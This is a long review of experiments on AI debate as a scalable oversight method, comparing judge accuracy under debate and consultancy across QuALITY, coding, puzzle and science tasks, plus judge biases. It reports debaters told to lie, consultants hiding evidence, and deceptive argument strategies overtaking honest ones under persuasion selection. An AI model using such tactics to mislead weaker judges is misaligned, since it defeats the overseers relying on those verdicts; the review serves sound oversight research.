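The writers had worked independently, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals. It also gave judges up to five minutes and let them abstain. Judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with only the text and excerpts, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with rebuttals as well. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped.

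Judges in both studies could search the text themselves, and in the second study they were right about three quarters of the time even without arguments. Debaters therefore had less to contribute than if judges could see only the passages the debaters chose to quote.

### Human debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

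The researchers repeated both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates and 80% of the GPT-4 consultancies. If the human experts were the more skilled persuaders, greater skill raised judges' accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 points in consultancy.

This comparison has only two levels of skill, and chance could explain either change. A better test would include many debaters of different strengths. Oddly, judges were right more often when GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer (87% of the time) than when it was a consultant for the correct one (74%). In debates, about a third of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations.

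### Twenty debaters from four models

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models: seven from GPT-4-Turbo, seven from Claude 2.1, five from GPT-3.5-Turbo and one from Claude 1.3. Debaters built from the same model differed in how many drafts they chose from and whether they revised their arguments after criticism.

To choose between drafts, the researchers paired each one with a dummy reply that said only that the opponent's answer was the best choice. They then asked GPT-4-Turbo, without showing it the story, which side was right, and kept the draft with the highest probability of winning. In a debate about a man who pretends to be an alien to get a job, one draft had a 99.98% chance of winning and another had 95.3%, so the debater used the first.

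In the versions where the debater revised its argument, a model that had read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of the argument. GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so this process favored arguments that suited the judge's preferences.

The debaters wrote opening arguments in the first round, attacked each other's arguments in the second and replied to the attacks in the third. Consultants had 300 words per turn, twice as many as each debater, so judges could read the same amount of text in both protocols.

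Both debaters received the same instructions except for the answer they had to defend. The researchers had tried giving advice on deception to the debater defending the wrong answer, but this often led the model to admit that its answer was wrong.

The ratings came from each debater's four tournament matches, and the judge's accuracy came from self-play on separate questions.

### Accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings

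In the self-play debates, Khan and colleagues found that a debater's aggregate rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy. Debaters also had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the incorrect one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings.

They compared debate with other protocols using GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts, the highest-rated debater across the three AI judges:

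| What the judge received | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which answered correctly 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the text.

The comparison used only 47 questions, so the AI judge's 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points. But debate also beat consultancy on the 400 questions used for self-play, with every AI judge the researchers tried.

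The correlation between rating and accuracy is less certain than it would be with 20 different models, because many of the 20 debaters were the same model with different numbers of drafts. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so much of the correlation could come from differences between four models.

Comparisons within a single model are better evidence, because only the selection of arguments changes. For both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, choosing from more drafts made the debater more persuasive and the judge more accurate. The gains stopped at about 16 drafts for GPT-4-Turbo, although its drafts were also more random at 32, which may have hurt their quality.

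Concessions probably don't explain the result, since they lower a debater's rating while making the judge more accurate. Choosing the most persuasive draft should also remove some concessions, which would make the judge's task harder.

The result depended partly on which model chose the drafts. When GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, chose them, GPT-4-Turbo was a less accurate judge, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. This check was rough because the researchers reused the ratings from the main tournament, though the new drafts may have changed the debaters' strength.

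Rebuttals seem to have mattered less than the theory of debate suggests. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after that. The researchers took this as a sign that the wrong side did better in later rounds. However, GPT-4-Turbo gave the wrong side's drafts a lower chance of winning as the rounds went on. The researchers kept three rounds because this was the fewest that let each debater criticize the other and then reply.

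### More persuasive consultants misled the judge

Khan and colleagues applied the same methods to consultants and got the opposite result. When consultants chose from more drafts, they became better at defending wrong answers relative to correct ones, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell.

The researchers suggest this is because training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers. In debate, those improved arguments also face stronger replies from the opponent.

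Part of the decline is arithmetic. If a consultant defends the correct answer half the time and the judge agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, the judge must accept at least 80% of the false answers. Even if the judge accepts every correct answer, it can be right at most 60% of the time. At a win rate of 100%, the judge is right exactly half the time.

The researchers included this last point when they fitted a line to the consultancy results. The point must be true, but no consultant in the experiment reached it, and including it helps the line slope downward. Debaters' ratings have no such ceiling, because one debater can win more only if another wins less. The two slopes therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

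Still, accuracy did not have to fall at every step. Suppose a consultant wins 70% of the time when arguing for correct answers and 30% when arguing for incorrect ones, so the judge is right 70% of the time. If the consultant improves to 90% with correct answers and stays at 30% with incorrect ones, its win rate rises from 50% to 60% and the judge's accuracy rises to 80%. The consultants in the experiment instead improved more when arguing for incorrect answers.

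### What human judges add

The human results in the table come from 953 verdicts by 21 paid judges. Khan and colleagues selected the judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, rather than by how often they were right, so the same method can be used when nobody can check the answers. The 60% baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, but the 28-point gap between it and debate is too large for the difference in questions to matter much.

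Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished debate. Judges had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts on finished debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, with more weight given to confident verdicts, raised accuracy on debates to between 95% and 98%.

These figures show that debate helped people, but not whether people did better with more persuasive debaters. To test this, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with two weaker debaters, collecting 519 verdicts on 32 other questions. One debater, Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts, had a rating of 79 across the AI judges. The other, GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, had a rating of −60. The strongest debater had a rating of 141.

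Human judges were less accurate with the two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the AI results would predict. But they were about equally accurate with those two, even though the two were 139 rating points apart and Claude was only 62 points behind GPT-4-Turbo. With three debaters and different questions, this is modest evidence that people judge more accurately when debaters are more persuasive. It also suggests that people and AI judges find different arguments persuasive.

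The researchers read all 161 cases in which a human judge was wrong. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the important evidence from a consultant who was hiding it.

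Better debaters should make fewer of the first kind of mistake, while better consultants should hide evidence more successfully. This fits the opposite trends in accuracy but doesn't prove the explanation. A more skilled debater on the wrong side may also find better ways to mislead, and a study of the judge's mistakes can't show how often the judge chose the right answer because the liar argued poorly.

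### Stronger and weaker AI judges

Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo judge the tournament debates. All three were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debating skill. GPT-4-Turbo had also chosen the drafts, so the results from the other two are evidence that the relation doesn't depend on the same model choosing the drafts and judging the debates.

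Stronger judges also saw larger differences between debaters. In the match between the version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, the three judges read identical debates:

| Judge | Claude 2.1's win rate | Implied lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 323 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.7% | 227 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 151 |

A weak judge guesses more often, which moves every win rate toward 50% and brings the ratings closer together. The same debater can therefore have a much smaller lead before a weak judge without arguing any worse.

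A stronger judge model could weigh two competing accounts more carefully, but it did little to improve results in consultancy, where it had only one account to assess.

### How much the quotations did

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments from the transcripts. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. With only arguments, the wrong side could lie more easily.

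This agrees with the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which excerpts helped people but adding arguments did not clearly help further. The evidence may have improved accuracy more than the persuasive writing around it. Human judges seemed to notice this too, as 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations than the weaker ones built from the same model.

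Checking the quotations was not enough by itself, because under the early instructions the AI judge gave as much weight to quotations marked as unverified as to verified ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the judge gave the unverified ones less weight. Their result therefore depends on having fixed the judge's most obvious weakness by hand, and on a source both sides accept as true. Without such a source, they note, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct.

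The researchers also tested debate without a hidden text, and it mostly failed. With GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge, debate beat simpler ways of answering on only one of ten question sets, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help the weaker Claude 2 with general knowledge questions. The paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, is therefore much broader than its evidence, which concerns debaters who can read a short story and judges who can't.

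The debaters had been trained to be honest and helpful, and the researchers don't know whether the result would hold for models inclined to deceive. Asking the models to defend wrong answers is only a partial test, since they often defended them badly. Models trained only to be helpful might lie better, but the researchers did not have access to any.

Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also fairly mild pressure to persuade, because it can select only arguments that the model would sometimes write anyway. It resembles a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained to repeat whatever wins, since both favor arguments the judge already finds persuasive. A debater trained for longer might learn tricks that work on an AI judge whether or not its answer is correct, and the relation between persuasiveness and accuracy could then disappear.

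### What later studies have repeated

The researchers ran the main experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, using models from 2023. Several generations of much more capable models have appeared since. Later studies have repeated parts of the experiments, but none of those described here repeated the 20-debater tournament with the leading models of 2026.

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the original code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, using 40 questions for each protocol. The judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate, 75% after a debate in which it could ask questions, and 85% when it could read the story.

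The judge was right 97.5% of the time when a consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% of the time when it defended the wrong one. These average 65%, although Fleming gives the average as 57.5%. Debate led to higher judge accuracy than either average.

Fleming's debaters wrote only one draft each, so this supports the finding that debate helps but not the finding that persuasiveness does. Their 82.5% was higher than the 76% the original study reported with 16 drafts, but both tests had so few questions that the difference means little.

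*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) tested the relation more closely. It used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The study varied the debaters' instructions rather than choosing between drafts, starting with 35 short instructions on how to argue, such as "You use data to help your argument" and "You lie". Debaters competed using these instructions, the losing half of the instructions were dropped, and a model wrote variations on the winning ones. After 20 rounds, a debater's Elo rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions.

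That figure probably overstates the relation. It comes from the smallest model and only ten questions. The researchers also kept one group of deliberately bad instructions, such as to use incoherent arguments, and selected them for losing. Including very weak debaters widens the range of ratings and can produce a high correlation even if the good debaters hardly differ in accuracy.

More worryingly, in a run with 100 questions, instructions based on reason and evidence led for most of the contest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two rounds. The researchers conclude that persuasion should not be the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

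They also compared this method with one that rewarded pairs of debaters for helping the judge find the correct answer. The instructions selected for persuasion did worse on the questions used to select them, but often did as well or better on new questions. Rewarding accuracy on a few questions with known answers can favor instructions that happen to suit those questions, and selecting for persuasion had the clearest advantage when there were few questions to learn from. With the middle-sized model and 100 questions, rewarding accuracy did slightly better.

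Other researchers have changed more of the experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters instead of selecting among their drafts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text and only one debating model, the newer Claude Opus 4.5. They found that debate helped people but gave most weaker AI judges no comparable benefit. With only one debating model, their study doesn't test whether more persuasive debaters would have done better.

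Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tested debaters and judges of many strengths on tasks including QuALITY. They treated the judge and the debaters as opponents and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. Models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings, the study's measure of general ability, were better judges, but their debater ratings were about the same as those of less able models.

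If more capable debaters had made judges more accurate, the judge would have beaten them more often, and their ratings in this game should have fallen. This result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 one, since a model can have a high Chatbot Arena rating without being especially good at winning debates. But it is a reason to doubt that using newer, generally more capable models as debaters will by itself make judges more accurate.

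## Does the relation hold when the judge can see everything the debaters see?

Judges in the reading-comprehension experiments couldn't read the story, so they depended on the debaters. More skilled debaters found better quotations, which taught the judge more. When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters have no hidden evidence to pass on. They can help only by reasoning better than the judge or knowing more about the subject, and the judge must be able to follow their arguments. Michael and colleagues caution that their results with hidden stories may not apply when the gap is in reasoning skill.

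This test is harder but closer to the problem debate is supposed to solve. Some weakening of the relation is to be expected. Suppose a judge already knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and nobody can talk it out of those answers. On the rest, it picks the correct answer with probability *q* after hearing the debate. Then

judge accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *q*

When the judge can't see the story, *k* is close to zero, so debaters who raise *q* from 60% to 80% raise accuracy by about 20 points. If the judge already knows 60% of the answers, the same improvement in *q* raises accuracy only from 84% to 92%.

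### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer.

The judge and the debaters saw the same material in the other six tasks: the ordinary version of GPQA, general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), grade-school mathematics, logic, and questions about images. In the logic task, PrOntoQA, the question is what follows from a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat". The correct option is a valid chain of reasoning, and the wrong one is the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped.

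Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024, debated each other. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. On tasks where the text was hidden from the judges, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was without help. Judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

The results were less encouraging on the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was alone (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. With four judges tested, one result at p = 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from debate, and that the debaters had no knowledge advantage over Gemini Pro 1.5.

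### Higher ratings without more accurate judges

The five debaters in the rating experiment were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings of their opening arguments.

All five had a higher rating when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. The gap was especially noticeable on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, but the debaters may not be the reason. If a judge is usually right without help, the correct side will be rated higher even when neither debater adds anything.

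On the tasks with a hidden text, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' aggregate rating, and the correct-side advantage seemed to grow slightly. On the mathematics, logic and knowledge tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and neither accuracy nor the advantage showed a clear trend. Kenton and colleagues conclude that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but less consistently than Khan and colleagues found. They doubt that the earlier result extends reliably beyond QuALITY.

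With so few debaters and debates, a modest relation could easily go unnoticed. If the 512 pairings were spread evenly over the eight text-only tasks, each pair of debaters met only about six times per task. But Engels and colleagues tested a larger range of models and also found that the debaters' general ability made little difference to the verdicts on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA.

The clearest case of persuasiveness and accuracy diverging comes from Gemini Pro 1.5. Its rating rose when it chose the best of four drafts, but judges were not significantly more accurate when both sides did this. One possible reason is that the better drafts helped the correct and incorrect sides about equally. The pressure to persuade was also milder than in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which selected from up to 32 drafts using the main judge's own probabilities. Here the debater model compared its drafts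 and picked the one it found most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for training debaters to win, since choosing the best draft is meant to imitate such training.

They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from the logic task, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. But when Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' mistakes, the most common problem they found was that the correct side had chosen poor quotations. A more skilled debater can choose better quotations, but may not be able to help a judge who cannot follow a valid argument.

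In 6 of the 12 wrongly judged TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous, and the debater defending the supposedly wrong answer found a reading that supported it. Counting all of these as the judge's mistakes seems harsh. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar problem with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge approved, but the automatic test required nine.

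An automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of the BigCodeBench tasks. In earlier debates on the same collection, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attributed the increase to faulty tasks and tests. Questions about a short story can also be ambiguous, but in programming a debater's answer can be correct and still fail the test.

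### Letting the AI choose which answer to defend

A real adviser would normally argue for the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues therefore examined *open consultancy*, in which a lone adviser chooses its answer, and *open debate*, in which one debater chooses and its opponent has to defend the other answer. They reused existing debates, looking at the side whose assigned answer matched the one the model would have given by itself. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of questions about images.

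In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to agree with the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they sided with the model's choice less often, which made them slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the model is right on 84% of questions. A judge who always follows it will be right 84% of the time but catch none of its mistakes. A judge who accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects half of its wrong ones will also be right about 84% of the time. If developers use the verdicts to train the model, the second judge is more useful, because the first rewards every error.

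Kenton and colleagues found that their strongest judge was about equally accurate under the two protocols on tasks where no text was hidden from it. On tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy was more accurate. The model was usually right on those tasks, so judges lost more accuracy by doubting it.

### Mathematics debates and trained judges

A smaller replication used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with a wrong answer and a faulty solution generated for each. Seven debaters, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each faced all the others in single-turn debates before four AI judges. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently more accurate than they were unaided. Higher-rated debaters did not make judges more accurate.

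A likely explanation is that the ratings apparently did not measure understanding of mathematics, so a higher-rated debater did not necessarily have more to teach the judge. GPT-4o was among the best in the group at mathematics, but it came fifth, sixth or last, depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, came first with two of the four judges.

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a more positive result with trained judges. Its questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Each question has nine wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible one for a debater to defend. The researchers trained each judge on 500 debates along with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. They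 tested the judges on 1,000 new questions, showing each debate in both orders.

| Debaters | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 as judge | Accuracy of GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind judge) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Two copies of the judge's own base model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, best of four drafts | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Accuracy also rose with the debaters' Elo ratings when a trained GPT-3.5 was the judge. An untrained GPT-3.5 ranked the debaters in a similar order, but none of them made it more accurate than the blind judge. That comparison is a little unfair to the untrained judge, since the blind judge had been trained on 500 questions of the same kind.

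Both sets of results can be true because a debate helps only if it contains useful information and the judge knows how to use it. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging debates is unfamiliar to AI models because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. Asking their judges to reason step by step before the verdict did not help and sometimes made them less accurate, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. Training could teach a judge when to defer to an argument. The questions may also have mattered. Kenton and colleagues drew the wrong answer at random from the available options, and a wrong answer chosen this way is often easier for a judge to dismiss without help.

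The relation between debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy remains somewhat uncertain even when the judge is trained. The judge in that test had learned from debates between copies of GPT-4o. As one commenter pointed out, it might have done worse with weaker debaters because their debates looked less familiar. It may also have learned what GPT-4o sounds like when it defends a false answer, which would help with GPT-4o but might fail with a model that lies more convincingly. Judges trained on debates between models of many different strengths did not improve, and the researchers think these judges learned to ignore the debates.

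GPT-4o mini gained 4.7 points as a judge of debates between copies of its own base model. The debaters could reason privately before each reply. If the judge had to give its verdict at once, the debaters knew more than it did in practice, so the gain is consistent with the idea that debaters must know more than the judge.

### A critic that checks answers better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to identifying when debate helps. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that changes one colored grid into another. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution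 without a critic.

The researchers measured judges by *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the deserving cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table gives the share of problems that debaters and judges could solve by themselves, and the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic:

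| Debaters and judge | Task | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

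The last two gains could easily be due to chance. The gains depended on how well the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the first three pairings, it did this better than the judge could with only the solution to look at, but in the last two, critic and judge were about equally good. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain why the gains differed, because it was almost the same for gpt-oss as for the larger Qwen pair, and even larger for the smaller Qwen pair.

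The judges also behaved differently across pairings. In the first three, they nearly always worked through the solution themselves, with or without a critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge checked the solution in 82% of correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of correct debate verdicts. It tended to summarize what the critic said instead of testing it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

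A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same work, objected that macro-F1 can mislead. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. A lone adviser makes judges more inclined to accept, so debate might look better merely because the judge accepts fewer solutions.

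The verdicts on code suggest that the improvement was real. When Qwen3.5-35B saw the critic's first message along with the solution, its acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for incorrect solutions and rose by 1.8 points for correct ones. A judge that had only become more suspicious would have accepted fewer correct solutions too.

That first message provided nearly all the benefit. Judges in the first three pairings gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A second lone adviser, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not help in the same way, so the benefit came from having someone check the answer and not just from more text. Rebuttals may matter more to a judge that cannot check the answer itself. In the mathematics training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a rebuttal round helped when the researchers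 stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fifty words, but made no difference when the judge was unrestricted.

These experiments do not directly test the relation between ratings and accuracy, because nobody rated the debaters and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the online discussion, the researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. It is closer to asking a second expert for an opinion.

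### How large the gap has to be

If debaters help by knowing more than the judge, a better judge should gain less from them. When Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the code debates, judged them in place of the smaller model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger model judged no worse than the smaller one, but it scored almost as well after hearing only the proposer (80.5) as after a debate (83.7). Part of the original gain also came from an instruction that made the smaller judge too skeptical of a lone adviser. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points for the smaller judge and a statistically insignificant 1.9 for the larger one.

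The gap between judge and debaters can also be too wide for debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add a set of mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. That ability cannot simply be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles but gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

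In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested very weak judges on 620 expert-level questions, chosen because two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after a debate, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two models' answers. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given about 65%.

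The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, each got roughly a quarter of the GPQA science questions right without help. After debates, GPT-4o mini was right 64% of the time with one pair of debaters and 69% with the other, while Gemma was right 50% and 47% of the time. Unlike Gemma, GPT-4o mini could apparently follow arguments about questions it could not answer on its own.

Debate therefore seems to work best when the debaters know much more than the judge about the answer but the judge can still check what they say. An Elo rating measures neither the gap in knowledge nor the judge's ability to check. In the reading-comprehension experiments, where the judge did not have the story, a higher rating probably went along with finding better evidence in it. In the mathematics debates, the debaters with high ratings often did not know the most mathematics.

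*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends relying on debate only after testing whether the critic labels answers more accurately than the judge does alone and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires questions with known answers.

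## How much does the result depend on who judges?

A persuasion rating describes how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge. Khan and colleagues found smaller gaps between debaters when the judge was weaker. Judges also have preferences unrelated to the strength of an argument, and these can change both the debaters' ranking and the gaps between them.

### Biases and what swapping removes

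AI judges often favor text from their own model family. This is hard to measure, because their own family's answers may actually be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having judges from four families of open models compare the same pairs of answers to general instructions. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. Across the four families, win rates averaged 6.7 percentage points higher with a judge from the same family, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. In a close contest, 6.7 points is equivalent to about 47 Elo points.

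Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's answers, and allowing for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Other studies found mixed results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of the preference in three model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

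None of these three studies used debates, but Kenton and colleagues suspected family preference in their debate ratings because both of their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability suggested. GPT-3.5 may instead have simply debated badly.

Showing the two arguments in both orders does not remove a judge's preference for models from its own family, since the judge still sees the same text. This preference cancels out in self-play because both debaters are the same model. In cross-play, it raises the favored debater's ratings for arguing both correct and incorrect answers, so the debater's aggregate rating goes up even though the judge is no more accurate.

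Swapping the order of the answers does help when a judge favors one position. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time and changed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order was swapped. A judge guessing at random would change only half of its verdicts, so guessing can't explain this. Kenton and colleagues found that position mattered more in debates than in the other formats they tested.

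Swapping cancels the advantage but loses information, because two opposite verdicts count as a tie. A debater with a true lead of 200 points should win 76% of the time. If 55% of its debates become ties and it wins 76% of the rest, it scores about 62% overall and its measured lead falls to about 83 points.

Swapping does not stop judges from favoring longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems in spoken conversation, reports a 17.3% preference for longer responses in AI judges and a 12.9% preference in people. Some of the longer responses may have been better, but Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse. Word limits like those in their tournament can reduce this bias.

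When debaters take turns, the last speaker may also have an advantage, as the second speakers did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025). Alternating who opens gives each side this advantage equally often, but it can still affect each verdict. The order may not always matter much, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and turn-based debates.

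People have biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who committed the crime in a detective story, then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. On average, human verdicts moved toward the rewritten side, which accused an innocent suspect half the time. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so these biases may sway people less in ordinary debates.

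### The same debates before people and AI models

In their 2026 study, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

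Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. They balanced the participants so that about half began with the correct general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen of them switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. Accuracy did not rise among the 80 people who questioned a lone consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

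The improvement after debate is clearer than the end result. Getting 53 out of 92 right is not reliably better than tossing a coin, and the final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group began 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

The AI judges started with much higher accuracy:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
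| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

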